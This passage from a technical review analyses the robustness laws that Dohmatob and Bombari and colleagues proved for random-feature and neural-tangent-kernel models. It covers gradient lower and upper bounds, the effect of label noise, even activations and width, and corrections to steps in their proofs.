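Dohmatob proves a finite-width counterpart of his infinite-width theorem. The inputs are again uniform on the unit sphere, the hidden weight vectors $w_j$ are random unit vectors, and $k$ grows in proportion to $d$. With probability tending to 1, every function $f(x) = \sum_i c_i K_{\mathrm{RF}}(x_i, x)$ with training error $\varepsilon < \zeta^2$ then satisfies

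$$\sqrt{G(f)} \;\gtrsim\; (\zeta^2 - \varepsilon)\sqrt{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors. As before, memorization forces a large parameter vector, and the Poincaré inequality turns this into a large gradient. Because there are only $k$ features, the second step can work directly with the output weights $v$. Let $C_W$ be the $k \times k$ covariance matrix of the numbers $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma(w_j^\top x)$ for a random input $x$. Then

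$$G(f) \;\gtrsim\; v^\top C_W\, v \;\ge\; \lambda_{\min}(C_W)\,\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

A model can therefore combine large output weights with a small gradient only if some combination of its neurons is nearly constant on the sphere. When $k$ is proportional to $d$, random neurons have no such combination, because $\lambda_{\min}(C_W)$ stays above a positive constant. This bound holds for the ReLU, the Gaussian error function and the absolute value, although the infinite-width theorem does not apply to the absolute value.

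The rate $\sqrt{n}$ is again the right one. When $n$, $d$ and $k$ all grow in proportion, Dohmatob shows that the minimum-norm interpolator has $\sqrt{G}$ of order $\sqrt{n}$, and so does the solution for any fixed ridge penalty. For the ReLU one can see why from a formula for the gradient energy, which holds up to small terms:

$$G(f) \approx \tfrac14 \lVert W^\top v\rVert^2 + \tfrac14 \lVert v\rVert^2.$$

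Here $\tfrac14\lVert W^\top v\rVert^2$ is the squared length of the average gradient, and $\tfrac14\lVert v\rVert^2$ arises because different neurons are active at different inputs. Even if the average gradient is zero, the model's steepness is proportional to the size of its output weights. Dohmatob takes the rate from Song Mei and Andrea Montanari's earlier formulas for the size of the trained model's output weights. The one exception to this rate is $n = k$ without a penalty, where $\sqrt{G}$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$.

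He also tested the law numerically with $d = 300$, widths from 100 to 1,000 and between 200 and 1,000 examples. Except near the values of $n$ where the gradient peaks, $\sqrt{G}$ grew linearly with $(\zeta^2 - \varepsilon)\sqrt{n}$, as the theorem predicts.

### Hidden weights that are not random

The same argument gives a bound for any given matrix $W$ of hidden weights:

$$\sqrt{G(f)} \;\gtrsim\; (\zeta^2 - \varepsilon)\,\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(C_W)}}{\lVert W\rVert_F}\,\sqrt{nd},$$

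where $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Both $\lambda_{\min}(C_W)$ and $\lVert W\rVert_F$ can be computed without labels, and Dohmatob proposes the bound as a way to evaluate trained networks. It says nothing about a network in which two neurons have the same hidden weights, since $\lambda_{\min}(C_W)$ is then zero.

A more serious problem for trained networks is that the theorem is stated for every $W$ at once, but its proof bounds the Rademacher complexity of a kernel chosen before the data are drawn, so the bound can fail if $W$ depends on the training data. For example, suppose a ReLU network has $n$ neurons whose hidden weights are the $n$ training inputs, and the labels are coin tosses. For $n = 100$ and $d = 100{,}000$, the inputs are so close to perpendicular that output weights $v_i \approx y_i$ fit every label. At a new input, about half the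 neurons are active, so the gradient is a sum of about 50 nearly perpendicular unit vectors and has norm about 7. The bound is of order $\sqrt{d} \approx 316$, and the gap grows without limit as $d$ increases. The theorem holds for random weights or weights pretrained on other data, but not for hidden weights fitted to the same examples.

### How the gradient changes with width

For random unit vectors, $\lVert W\rVert_F = \sqrt{k}$ and the bound is of order $\sqrt{nd/k}$. The universal law of robustness, a lower bound for any model of a given size, has the same order here. The random-features bound is of order $\sqrt{n}$ when $k$ is proportional to $d$, but it shrinks as the network widens and is uninformative once $k$ reaches $nd$. The bound alone does not show whether the gradient also shrinks.

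The example with 100 coin-toss labels in 1,000 dimensions settles this for one case. Scale the weights again so that $w_j^\top x$ has variance 1. Since $\hat\theta = \Phi^\top c$ with $c = K^{-1}y$, the gradient of the trained model at a new input is

$$\nabla \hat f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma'(w_j^\top x)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, \sigma(w_j^\top x_i)\Big) w_j,$$

an average over $k$ random neurons. With infinitely many neurons the average equals its expectation, the infinite-width gradient. With $k$ neurons there is a random error on top, as in any average over a finite sample. Each $w_j$ has squared length $d$, so this error is considerable in high dimension. For $k > n$, the approximations used for infinite width give

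$$G_k \;\approx\; G_\infty + \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(z)^2]\;\frac{d}{k-n}\;\lVert \hat f_\infty\rVert_K^2,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $\lVert \hat f_\infty\rVert_K^2$, the squared norm of the infinite-width interpolator, is of order $n$. The denominator is $k - n$ instead of $k$ because a kernel matrix built from few neurons is noisy, and fitting the labels with it takes larger coefficients. The gradient norms come out as follows:

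| Width $k$ | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 40 | about 52 |
| 1,000 | about 15 | about 17 |
| 10,000 | about 8.3 | about 5.3 |
| 100,000 | about 7.4 | about 1.7 |
| infinite | about 7.3 | about 0.6 |

Increasing the width from 200 to 10,000 neurons makes the ReLU model's gradient almost five times smaller. The next 90,000 neurons reduce it by only another tenth, and adding more has almost no effect. The absolute value has an average slope of zero, and the gradient of a model with this activation keeps shrinking as neurons are added.

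For a wide model, the random error is of order $\sqrt{nd/k}$, the same rate as Dohmatob's bound. His bound therefore describes only the part of the gradient that extra neurons remove. At $k = nd = 100{,}000$, where the bound becomes trivial, the ReLU model still has a gradient of 7.4.

### Peaks in the gradient

The factor $1/(k-n)$ also means that the gradient becomes very large when the number of neurons is close to the number of examples. In an experiment, Dohmatob fixed $d = 300$ and $k = 600$, gave the labels noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and increased $n$ from 100 to 1,200. Both the gradient and the test error peaked at $n = d = 300$ and at $n = k = 600$. Earlier work had described this pattern for test error and called it multiple descent, and Dohmatob reports it for robustness for the first time.

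At $n = k$ the features can only just fit the labels. The kernel matrix is nearly singular, and $K^{-1}y$ is very large because the model can barely fit some combinations of labels. The theorem for proportional growth predicts this peak. Dohmatob doesn't explain the peak at $n = d$, but the linear part of the kernel, which acts like ridge regression, suggests a reason. Plain linear regression also blows up at $n = d$, and a small penalty would lower that peak without removing it.

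More label noise made the peaks higher, and an explicit ridge penalty removed them. An NTK model with $d = 50$ and $k = 40$ behaved similarly, with peaks at $n = k$ and at $n = kd = 2{,}000$, the number of its parameters.

As the number of neurons grows with the data fixed, the peak at $n = k$ occurs when the model first has enough neurons to interpolate. The model is most fragile there, and some of the benefit credited to width comes only from moving away from this peak.

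*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (Fisher, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect of training an RF model on the target's slope along a few directions as well as on labels, a possible way to make a wide model less steep. The calculation relies partly on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and agrees with the paper's simulations. In an example with a ReLU model and noiseless data, the errors in both the predicted values and the predicted gradients rose to a peak and fell again as the number of neurons grew. Adding slope data moved the peak. For models with many more neurons than examples, it improved the predicted gradients only slightly and made the predicted values worse.

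This is different from measuring sensitivity, since a flat model can still have the wrong gradient when the target is steep. The example also used slopes along only one of 100 directions, so full gradients might still help more.

### How label noise reaches the gradient

Bombari and colleagues prove a lower bound that does not shrink as $k$ grows. If the output weights start at zero and $k$ is much larger than both $n$ and $d$, then with high probability the minimum-norm interpolator's sensitivity at a new input is at least of order $n^{1/6}$. Their inputs have norm $\sqrt{d}$, and they omit the factor $1/\sqrt{k}$ from the features, so in this derivation the entries of $K$ are $k$ times larger than before.

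The gradient of the trained model is linear in the labels,

$$\nabla \hat f(x) = A(x)\,y, \qquad A(x) = \nabla\Phi(x)^\top\, \Phi^\top K^{-1},$$

where $A(x)$ is a $d \times n$ matrix. Its $i$-th column is the change in the gradient when the $i$-th label goes up by 1. The matrix depends on the inputs and the random weights but not on the label noise. If $g$ now stands for the vector of noiseless labels and $\varepsilon$ for the vector of noise, averaging over the noise gives

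$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A(g + \varepsilon)\rVert^2 = \lVert A g\rVert^2 + \zeta^2\,\lVert A\rVert_F^2.$$

The cross term averages to zero, so the target cannot cancel the effect of the noise except by luck. Bombari and colleagues show that such luck is very unlikely when the noise acts on the gradient in many different directions, and obtain

$$S(x) \;\ge\; \frac{\zeta}{2}\,\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert A(x)\rVert_F$$

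with high probability, whatever the target. For a linear model $A$ is simply $X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}$, and $\lVert A\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of diagonal entries that came to 111 for the coin tosses.

### The interaction matrix

Dividing the norm of $\nabla\Phi(x)^\top\Phi^\top$ by the largest eigenvalue of $K$ bounds $\lVert A\rVert_F$ from below, but for many activations the bound is too weak to be useful. ReLU features, for example, are never negative, so all feature vectors share a large average. That average alone gives $K$ an eigenvalue of order $kn$, which reduces the lower bound to order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

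Bombari and colleagues therefore subtract the average feature vector from the training features. Write $\tilde\Phi$ for the centred features and $\tilde K = \tilde\Phi\tilde\Phi^\top$ for their kernel matrix. Most of the technical work goes into showing that centring changes $\lVert A\rVert_F$ by at most a term of order $\sqrt{n+d}/d$. Up to this term,

$$\lVert A(x)\rVert_F \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert \mathcal{I}(x)\rVert_F}{\lambda_{\max}(\tilde K)}, \qquad \mathcal{I}(x) = \nabla\Phi(x)^\top\,\tilde\Phi^\top.$$

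The interaction matrix $\mathcal{I}(x)$ combines the gradient of the features at the new input with the features of the training inputs, whereas $\tilde K$ does not involve the new input.

The $i$-th column of the interaction matrix is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma'(w_j^\top x)\;\tilde\sigma(w_j^\top x_i)\; w_j,$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ is the centred activation. The vectors $w_j$ are random with mean zero, so they would average out if the two factors in front of them were independent of $w_j$. But a neuron whose weights happen to point slightly towards $x_i$ has a different value of $\tilde\sigma(w_j^\top x_i)$ from one that points slightly away. This leaves an average contribution of

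$$\frac{1}{d}\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x)\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x_i)\,x_i$$

from each neuron. There is a similar contribution along $x$, which centring cancels.

Since $x$ and $x_i$ are almost perpendicular, $w_j^\top x$ and $w_j^\top x_i$ behave like independent Gaussian variables. The product of the two slopes then averages to $m^2$, where $m = \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(z)]$ is the average slope of the activation. Adding up $k$ neurons gives

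$$\mathcal{I}(x) \approx \frac{k\,m^2}{d}\,X^\top, \qquad \lVert \mathcal{I}(x)\rVert_F \approx m^2\, k\,\sqrt{n/d}.$$

The interaction matrix is thus close to a multiple of the data matrix and hardly depends on $x$. Changing a label changes the gradient by a combination of training inputs, much as in linear regression. The number of neurons $k$ enters only as a common factor, which also appears in the kernel matrix.

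The sum over neurons also has a random error of length about $\sqrt{k}$ per column, compared with $m^2 k/\sqrt{d}$ for the main term. The main term dominates only if $k$ is much larger than $d$, which the theorem assumes. If $m = 0$, there is no main term, and the random errors contribute a sensitivity of order $\sqrt{nd/k}$, which explains why the gradient of the absolute-value model keeps falling in the table.

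### From $d/\sqrt{n}$ to $n^{1/6}$

The largest eigenvalue of $\tilde K$ is at most of order $k(1 + n/d)$. With $\lVert x\rVert = \sqrt{d}$, the pieces multiply to

$$S(x) \;\gtrsim\; \zeta\,\sqrt{d}\;\cdot\;\frac{m^2\,k\sqrt{n/d}}{k\,(1 + n/d)} \;=\; \zeta\, m^2\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n/d},$$

and the width $k$ cancels. For $n$ below $d$ the result is of order $\sqrt{n}$, in agreement with the infinite-width theorem. For $n$ above $d$ it is of order $d/\sqrt{n}$, which falls as the dataset grows. Bombari and colleagues assume that $n$ is much smaller than $d^{3/2}$, or equivalently that $d$ is much larger than $n^{2/3}$. Then $d/\sqrt{n}$ is larger than $n^{2/3 - 1/2} = n^{1/6}$. The stated rate is therefore the worst case over the permitted range, and the bound is much stronger when $n$ is close to $d$.

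The published proof replaces $1 + n/d$ by $n/d$, which is valid only when $n$ is at least of order $d$, and arrives at $d/\sqrt{n}$ for every $n$. With 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, $d/\sqrt{n}$ would be 100, but a very wide ReLU model trained on coin-toss labels has a sensitivity of about 7. Using the paper's own estimate of the largest eigenvalue fixes the step, and since $\sqrt{n}$ is larger than $n^{1/6}$, the theorem holds as stated.

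For $d = 1{,}000$, ignoring constants, the corrected expression is about 9 at $n = 100$, 16 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 9 at $n = 10{,}000$. The later decrease is real, at least for the linear part of the model. When $n$ is several times $d$, a linear function has too few free parameters to follow individual labels, so the model fits them almost entirely through spikes at the training points. The linear part is then close to an ordinary least-squares fit, which averages out the noise of many examples. The remaining noise has norm about $\zeta d/\sqrt{n}$ for inputs of norm 1, the same rate as in the theorem.

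The guarantee is weak in absolute terms, because the sixth root grows slowly (the sixth root of a million is 10) and the constant in front is unspecified. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the noise adds less sensitivity than a linear target with outputs of order 1 already has, which is about 32.

### Which assumptions matter

The requirement that $k$ be much larger than $n$ and $d$ is a mild restriction, because the theorem is meant for very wide models and narrower ones tend to be steeper.

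The condition $n \ll d^{3/2}$ appears to be a limitation of the proof, which uses it to keep the centring error of order $\sqrt{n+d}/d$ below the main term and to estimate the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. The final expression $d/\sqrt{n}$ stays above a constant until $n$ reaches $d^2$, so a sharper proof might cover larger $n$. Bombari and colleagues leave this open. CIFAR-10 satisfies the condition if one ignores logarithmic factors, since it has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each and $d^{3/2} \approx 170{,}000$. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, does not, since it has 60,000 images of 784 pixels and $d^{3/2} \approx 22{,}000$.

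The activation must be nonlinear, and it and its first two derivatives must be Lipschitz. The sigmoid, tanh and softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU) qualify, but the ReLU does not, because its slope jumps at zero. This restriction also seems technical, since the infinite-width theorem covers the ReLU and gives the same rate for $n < d$.

The conditions on the data are milder than those in Dohmatob's theorems. The inputs must have mean zero and norm $\sqrt{d}$, which preprocessing can arrange approximately. They must also be concentrated, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Data drawn uniformly from a sphere or a cube satisfy this, as do images from a generative adversarial network, but well-separated clusters do not.

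The result requires label noise and a nonzero average slope. Without label noise, $\zeta$ and the bound are both zero. If the average slope is zero, the main term of the interaction matrix disappears.

Dohmatob's bounds hold for a whole family of fits, including those with a ridge penalty, but the bound for very wide models applies only to the minimum-norm interpolator. A sufficiently wide model also has output weights that fit the noise robustly, because enough random ReLU neurons can approximate any even function on the sphere, including one that rises to $y_i$ on small caps around $x_i$ and $-x_i$ and is zero elsewhere. The width this takes may be extremely large. Gradient descent from zero does not find these weights, because their norm is larger than that of the steep minimum-norm solution.

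### Experiments with tanh and $x^2$

Bombari and colleagues measured the sensitivity of trained RF models as $k$ grew, for $n = 400$, 800 and 1,600. They used Gaussian inputs with $d = 1{,}000$ and images from two classes each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over ten trials. They compared tanh, whose average slope is positive, with $\sigma(t) = t^2$, whose average slope is zero.

On the Gaussian data, the sensitivity of the tanh models levelled off at large widths, while that of the $t^2$ models kept falling and was much lower throughout. The activation had a similar effect on both image datasets. The theory does not cover $t^2$, because its slope is unbounded. The cosine does meet every condition on the activation except the one on the average slope, and in a further experiment the cosine models were again much less sensitive than the softplus models.

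The image results are more informative than the Gaussian ones, because photographs and digits are far from the nearly perpendicular inputs used in the proof. The image results suggest that the average slope also matters outside the theorem's setting.

Low sensitivity alone is not a reason to build RF models from even activations, those with $\sigma(-t) = \sigma(t)$, such as $t^2$, the cosine and the absolute value. With such an activation, every neuron, and therefore the whole model, gives the same output at $x$ and $-x$, so the model cannot learn a linear target, however many neurons it has. When $n$ is of order $d$, a very wide model of this kind is also nearly constant at new inputs, so if the labels depend on the input, it is insensitive because it has learned almost nothing.

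## Tangent-kernel models and the symmetry of the activation

An RF model with a common activation such as tanh is fragile regardless of how many neurons it has. An NTK model, which has $d$ parameters per neuron, can avoid this fragility if its activation is even. The minimum-norm interpolator's sensitivity can then stay bounded, even with labels assigned by coin toss, provided the number of neurons is somewhat larger than the number of examples and at most about $d$. Very wide NTK models with the ReLU or tanh are still fragile.

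### A lower bound that shrinks with width

Dohmatob's lower bound for finite-width NTK models assumes inputs uniform on the unit sphere, random unit vectors as hidden weights, a width $k$ proportional to $d$, and $n$ at least of order $k$. With probability tending to 1, every function $f(x) = \sum_i c_i K_{\mathrm{NTK}}(x_i, x)$ with training error $\varepsilon < \zeta^2$ then satisfies

$$\sqrt{G(f)} \;\gtrsim\; (\zeta^2 - \varepsilon)\sqrt{n/k},$$

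up to logarithmic factors. Since $p = kd$, the right-hand side has the order $\sqrt{nd/p}$ of the universal law of robustness. Once $k$ reaches the order of $n$, the bound is no larger than a constant, so it cannot rule out a robust model there.

The proof follows the one for RF models. Memorization requires the parameter vector to have norm at least of order $\sqrt{n}$, and the gradient energy is at least of the order of that vector's squared norm times the smallest eigenvalue of $C$, the covariance matrix of $\sqrt{d}\,\Phi_{\mathrm{NTK}}(x)$. Dohmatob puts this eigenvalue at order $1/k$. This argument cannot give a better rate for any activation with slope at most 1, because the $kd$ eigenvalues of $C$ then add up to at most $d$, so the smallest is at most $1/k$.

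One step of the proof is wrong as stated. To compute $C$, Dohmatob treats the slopes $\sigma'(w_j^\top x)$ as independent of the input $x$ because the weights are. For $\sigma(t) = t^2$ and $k < d$, this gives a positive smallest eigenvalue. The true one is zero, because the contributions of the first two neurons cancel at every input when $b_1 = w_2$, $b_2 = -w_1$ and every other $b_j$ is zero. This counterexample doesn't work for the ReLU, tanh or the absolute value, whose slopes are not linear, so the bound is probably right for them.

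The slopes of the ReLU and the absolute value jump at zero, so a finite-width NTK model built from either is discontinuous wherever $w_j^\top x = 0$ for some neuron. The model's Lipschitz constant is infinite, and the gradient between the jumps understates how much the output can change.

In Dohmatob's NTK experiment, $\sqrt{G}$ grew linearly with $(\zeta^2 - \varepsilon)\sqrt{n/k}$ away from the peaks. But he never varied the width, so the experiment supports the growth with $\sqrt{n}$ but does not test the dependence on $k$.

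### An upper bound for even activations

Dohmatob's abstract describes all his lower bounds as tight, but the first upper bound for NTK models came from Bombari and colleagues. They start from a network with $2k$ neurons and train only the hidden weights:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma(w_j^\top x) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma(u_j^\top x), \qquad u_j = w_j \text{ at the start.}$$

The two halves cancel at initialization, so the output starts at zero everywhere. The linearization has $p = 2kd$ parameters. Because paired neurons have the same features up to sign, the linearization makes the same predictions as an unpaired $k$-neuron NTK model whose parameters start at zero.

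The theorem has the following conditions:

- The inputs have mean zero and norm $\sqrt{d}$ and are concentrated, as in the RF theorem.
- The activation is nonlinear and even, and its slope is Lipschitz. The functions $t^2$ and $\cos t$ qualify, but the ReLU, tanh and the absolute value do not.
- $kd$ is much larger than $n\log^8 n$. Apart from the logarithms, this is the least that interpolation requires.
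- $k$ is at most of order $d$.
- The label vector has norm of order $\sqrt{n}$. There is no assumption about the target or the noise, so coin tosses are allowed.

With high probability, the minimum-norm interpolator's sensitivity at a new input then satisfies

$$S(x) \;\lesssim\; \log k\,\Big(1 + \sqrt{n/k}\Big)\sqrt{n/k}.$$

When $k$ is at least of order $n$, the factor in parentheses is bounded, so the upper bound matches the lower bound's rate of $\sqrt{nd/p}$ up to a logarithm. The upper bound stays below a constant once $k$ exceeds $n$ by a factor of about $\log^2 k$. For narrower models, it is of order $\log k \cdot n/k$, well above the lower bound. For instance, with ten times as many examples as neurons, the upper bound is about 10 and the lower bound about 3, ignoring constants and logarithms.

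### How the slopes cancel

For a model that starts from zero, Bombari and colleagues split the sensitivity into factors that they can bound separately:

$$S(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\big\lVert \nabla\Phi(x)^\top \Phi^\top K^{-1} y\big\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\;\big\lVert \nabla\Phi(x)^\top\Phi^\top\big\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}\;\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}(K)}\;\lVert y\rVert.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. By assumption, $\lVert y\rVert$ is of order $\sqrt{n}$.

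To bound the kernel matrix, they use a theorem from their earlier work on memorization. A training feature vector contains one copy of $x_i$ per neuron, multiplied by that neuron's slope, so its squared length, which is a diagonal entry of $K$, is of order $kd$. The theorem shows that the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ has the same order, so no combination of the training features comes close to cancelling. Even the hardest labels can therefore be fitted with coefficients $K^{-1}y$ of norm at most of order $\sqrt{n}/(kd)$.

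The remaining factor is the NTK version of the interaction matrix, without the centring that the RF proof needed. The input appears twice in each NTK feature $\sigma'(w_j^\top x)\,x$, so the product rule gives the $i$-th column two parts:

$$2\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma'(w_j^\top x)\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x_i)\Big)x_i \;+\; 2\,(x_i^\top x)\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma''(w_j^\top x)\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x_i)\,w_j.$$

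The coefficient of $x_i$ involves a sum of $k$ products of two slopes. As in the RF proof, each product averages to $m^2$, where $m$ is the activation's average slope. An even activation has an odd slope function, so positive and negative slopes are equally likely and $m = 0$. The products then largely cancel, and their sum is at most of order $\sqrt{k}\log k$ for all training inputs at once. When $m \neq 0$, the sum is about $m^2 k$. With 1,000 neurons, the sum is typically about 3% of $\sum_j \sigma'(w_j^\top x_i)^2$ for $t^2$, compared with 79% for tanh.

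Mean-zero data matter here too, because they keep the norm of the data matrix $X$ at order $\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{d}$. This part of the interaction matrix therefore has norm at most of order $\sqrt{k}\log k\,(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{d})$. A shared mean of length, say, $\sqrt{d}/2$ would raise the norm of $X$ to order $\sqrt{nd}$.

In the part containing $w_j$, mean-zero data keep every $|x_i^\top x|$ below order $\sqrt{d}\log k$. Evenness centres the $n \times k$ matrix of slopes $\sigma'(w_j^\top x_i)$, which then has norm of order $\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{k}$, whereas a nonzero average slope would give $\sqrt{nk}$. The matrix of hidden weights has bounded norm only if $k$ is at most of order $d$, which is one reason for that condition. Both parts together are at most of order $\log k\,\sqrt{d}\,(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{k})$, and

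$$S(x) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{d}\;\cdot\;\log k\,\sqrt{d}\,\big(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{k}\big)\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{kd}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{n},$$

in which $d$ cancels and the stated bound remains.

For an activation with $m \neq 0$, the coefficient of $x_i$ is of order $k$, and its contribution to the upper bound becomes $\sqrt{n}\,(1 + \sqrt{n/d})$ at any width. For $n < d$, this upper bound has the same order as the infinite-width lower bound, though an upper bound can't prove that tanh models are fragile.

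The cancellation in the coefficient of $x_i$ uses only $m = 0$, which also holds for some activations that are not even. For example, $\sigma(t) = \sin t - e^{-1/2}\,t$ is odd, but its average slope is zero and its infinite-width kernel has no linear part. The average slope may therefore be the relevant property, rather than the symmetry.

### Where the guarantee ends

The condition that $k$ be at most of order $d$ restricts the result considerably. Bounded sensitivity requires somewhat more neurons than examples, so $n$ must be smaller than $d$. CIFAR-10, for example, has about 16 times as many training images as values per image, so at $k = d$ the bound for a dataset of this shape is of order $n/k \approx 16$, even without the logarithmic factor.

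Bombari and colleagues call the condition "purely technical". A direct calculation for $\sigma(t) = t^2$ suggests that it is more than that. For coin-toss labels and unit-norm inputs, and with $n$ much smaller than both $kd$ and $d^2$, the kernel matrix is nearly diagonal apart from a small constant in every entry. The interpolator is then close to

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i^\top x)(x_i^\top A\,x), \qquad A = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j w_j^\top,$$

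with weights scaled so that $w_j^\top x$ has variance 1. Averaging the squared gradient over the labels, weights and inputs gives

$$G \;\approx\; \frac{2n}{k} + \frac{4n}{d}.$$

For 100 coin tosses in 1,000 dimensions, the gradient norm is about 1.5 with 100 neurons and 0.8 with 1,000, and it tends to 0.63 as the width grows. The term $4n/d$ does not depend on the width and is harmless as long as $n$ is below $d$. But with 10,000 coin tosses in 1,000 dimensions, this term alone contributes a gradient norm of 6.3. With a million neurons, the model would have $100nd$ parameters, and its gradient norm would still be about 6.

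The reason is that a $t^2$ model can only compute quadratic forms $x^\top M x$, which have $d(d+1)/2$ free coefficients. Beyond about $d$ neurons, adding more increases the number of parameters but yields no new functions. Substituting $d^2/2$ for $p$ in $\sqrt{nd/p}$ gives $\sqrt{2n/d}$, which has the same order as the calculated floor. Models with other even activations can represent more than quadratic forms, but for $n$ between $d$ and $d^2$, the quadratic part of their infinite-width kernel contributes a gradient of the same order, $\sqrt{n/d}$. The paper's claim that even-activation NTK models are robust as soon as $p > nd$ therefore needs the restriction on $k$.

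Bounded sensitivity also does not keep the sign of the output stable. On the sphere, the Poincaré inequality limits the standard deviation of the output at new inputs to about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the square root of the gradient energy. In the example with 100 labels and 1,000 neurons, typical outputs are around 0.02, and moving a new input by about 2% of its norm usually flips the sign. The linear interpolator of the same data has a gradient almost 14 times as large, but its sign flips at about the same distance. The theorem rules out changes as large as a label, which is a sensible criterion when the labels are coin tosses, because the best prediction is then zero.

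### Which conjecture the theorem answers

Bubeck and colleagues made two conjectures about two-layer networks with $k$ neurons that fit coin-toss labels exactly. Conjecture 1 is that every such network has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/k}$ on the sphere. Conjecture 2 is that some activation and choice of weights achieve this rate whenever $k$ lies between order $n/d$ and order $n$, and $n$ is at most polynomial in $d$. Bombari and colleagues present their theorem as a positive answer to Conjecture 2, for a slightly different notion of sensitivity. They rely on lazy training with suitably rescaled initial weights to get from the linear model to a network.

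The two measures of robustness can differ substantially. The theorem concerns a new random input, while the Lipschitz constant also covers inputs near the training data, where the model has its spikes. For the $t^2$ model with $n = k = 1{,}000$ and $d = 100{,}000$, the same approximations give a sensitivity of about 1.4 at a new input but about $\sqrt{d/k} = 10$ at a training input. The Lipschitz constant therefore grows without limit as $d$ grows with $n$ and $k$ fixed, whereas Conjecture 2 requires it to stay bounded.

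The ranges of width also barely overlap. The theorem attains $\sqrt{n/k}$ only for $k$ of order $n$ or more, and Conjecture 2 concerns $k$ up to order $n$. The two ranges meet at one neuron per example, where Bubeck and colleagues' network of caps already has a Lipschitz constant of 10. For smaller $k$, the theorem gives roughly $n/k$. Bubeck and colleagues had already proved a Lipschitz bound of order $n\log d/k$, using a ReLU network in which each neuron fits a group of $n/k$ examples with the same label.

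The new part is how the weights are found. Bubeck and colleagues choose theirs by hand, while gradient descent on the linearized network reaches the minimum-norm interpolator. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, still lists as open whether two-layer networks can achieve $\sqrt{n/k}$, up to logarithms, for all $k$ much smaller than $n$.

### Fragile and robust tangent kernels

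Dohmatob proves that infinite-width NTK models with $n < d$ have a sensitivity of at least order $\sqrt{n}$, while Bombari and colleagues prove that the sensitivity can stay bounded for $n < d$. The theorems are compatible because they cover different activations.

| Result | Activation | Width and data | Sensitivity, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmatob, infinite width | nonzero average slope, such as ReLU or tanh | $n < d$ | at least $\sqrt{n}$ |
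| Dohmatob, finite width | includes ReLU, tanh and absolute value | $k$ proportional to $d$, $n$ at least of order $k$ | at least $\sqrt{n/k}$ |
| Bombari and colleagues | even with a Lipschitz slope, such as $t^2$ or cosine | $k$ at most of order $d$ | at most $\big(1+\sqrt{n/k}\big)\sqrt{n/k}$ |

The infinite-width theorem requires a kernel with a linear part. The kernel of an even activation has none, so the model can fit the noise with spikes alone. For 100 points in 1,000 dimensions with coin-toss labels, the infinite-width gradient norm is about 8 for tanh and 4.9 for the ReLU, but 0.63 for $t^2$.

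Bombari and colleagues observed the same contrast at finite width when they repeated their RF experiments with NTK models on the same kinds of data. On the Gaussian data, the sensitivity of the $t^2$ models kept falling as they added neurons, while the sensitivity of the tanh models levelled off at a value about ten times as large. In a second set of experiments, softplus models were much more sensitive than cosine models.

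For NTK models, $t^2$ meets the theorem's conditions on the activation, so these experiments test the theorem more directly than the RF experiments test the RF theorem. The gap between tanh and $t^2$ also appeared on the images. The plateau for tanh is expected from the linear part of the kernel, since extra neurons only bring the model closer to its infinite-width limit.

### Non-even activations at finite width

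Bombari and colleagues conjecture that the symmetry of the activation may be fundamental for robustness, but leave the non-even case unproved. Part of that case follows from Dohmatob's infinite-width theorem. For a fixed training set, the kernel and its gradient are averages over $k$ random neurons, so they converge as $k$ grows. If $n < d$ and the activation is smooth with a nonzero average slope, as tanh is, a sufficiently wide NTK model therefore has sensitivity of at least order $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithms. This argument doesn't show how wide the model must be, and it doesn't cover widths between $n$ and $d$, where models with even activations are provably robust. It also doesn't apply when $n$ exceeds $d$.

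Most later work still studies very wide networks. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) extends a result on linear models to two-layer ReLU networks in the NTK regime. It finds that when gradient descent fits the noise and the solution still predicts well on ordinary test data, that solution is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, object that the 2024 paper's assumptions about the target effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model.

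Their own theorems avoid this assumption but hold the input dimension $d$ fixed while $n$ grows. They study infinitely wide ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers and measure adversarial risk, the expected squared error after an attacker moves the test input by up to $r$. With Gaussian noise, the minimum-norm interpolator's adversarial risk is at least of order $\log(n r^d)$, so it diverges whenever $n r^d$ tends to infinity.

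In a fixed dimension $d$, a ball of radius $r$ around a test input contains about $n r^d$ training inputs, and an attacker can move the test input to the one with the worst label. An interpolator reproduces that label, including its noise, and the largest of $N$ Gaussian noise values has a square of order $\log N$. This argument applies to any function that fits the labels exactly, so it has little to do with the linear part of a kernel, and an even activation offers no protection. In high dimension the attack fails because a small ball around a new input contains no training input unless $n$ is exponentially large in $d$.

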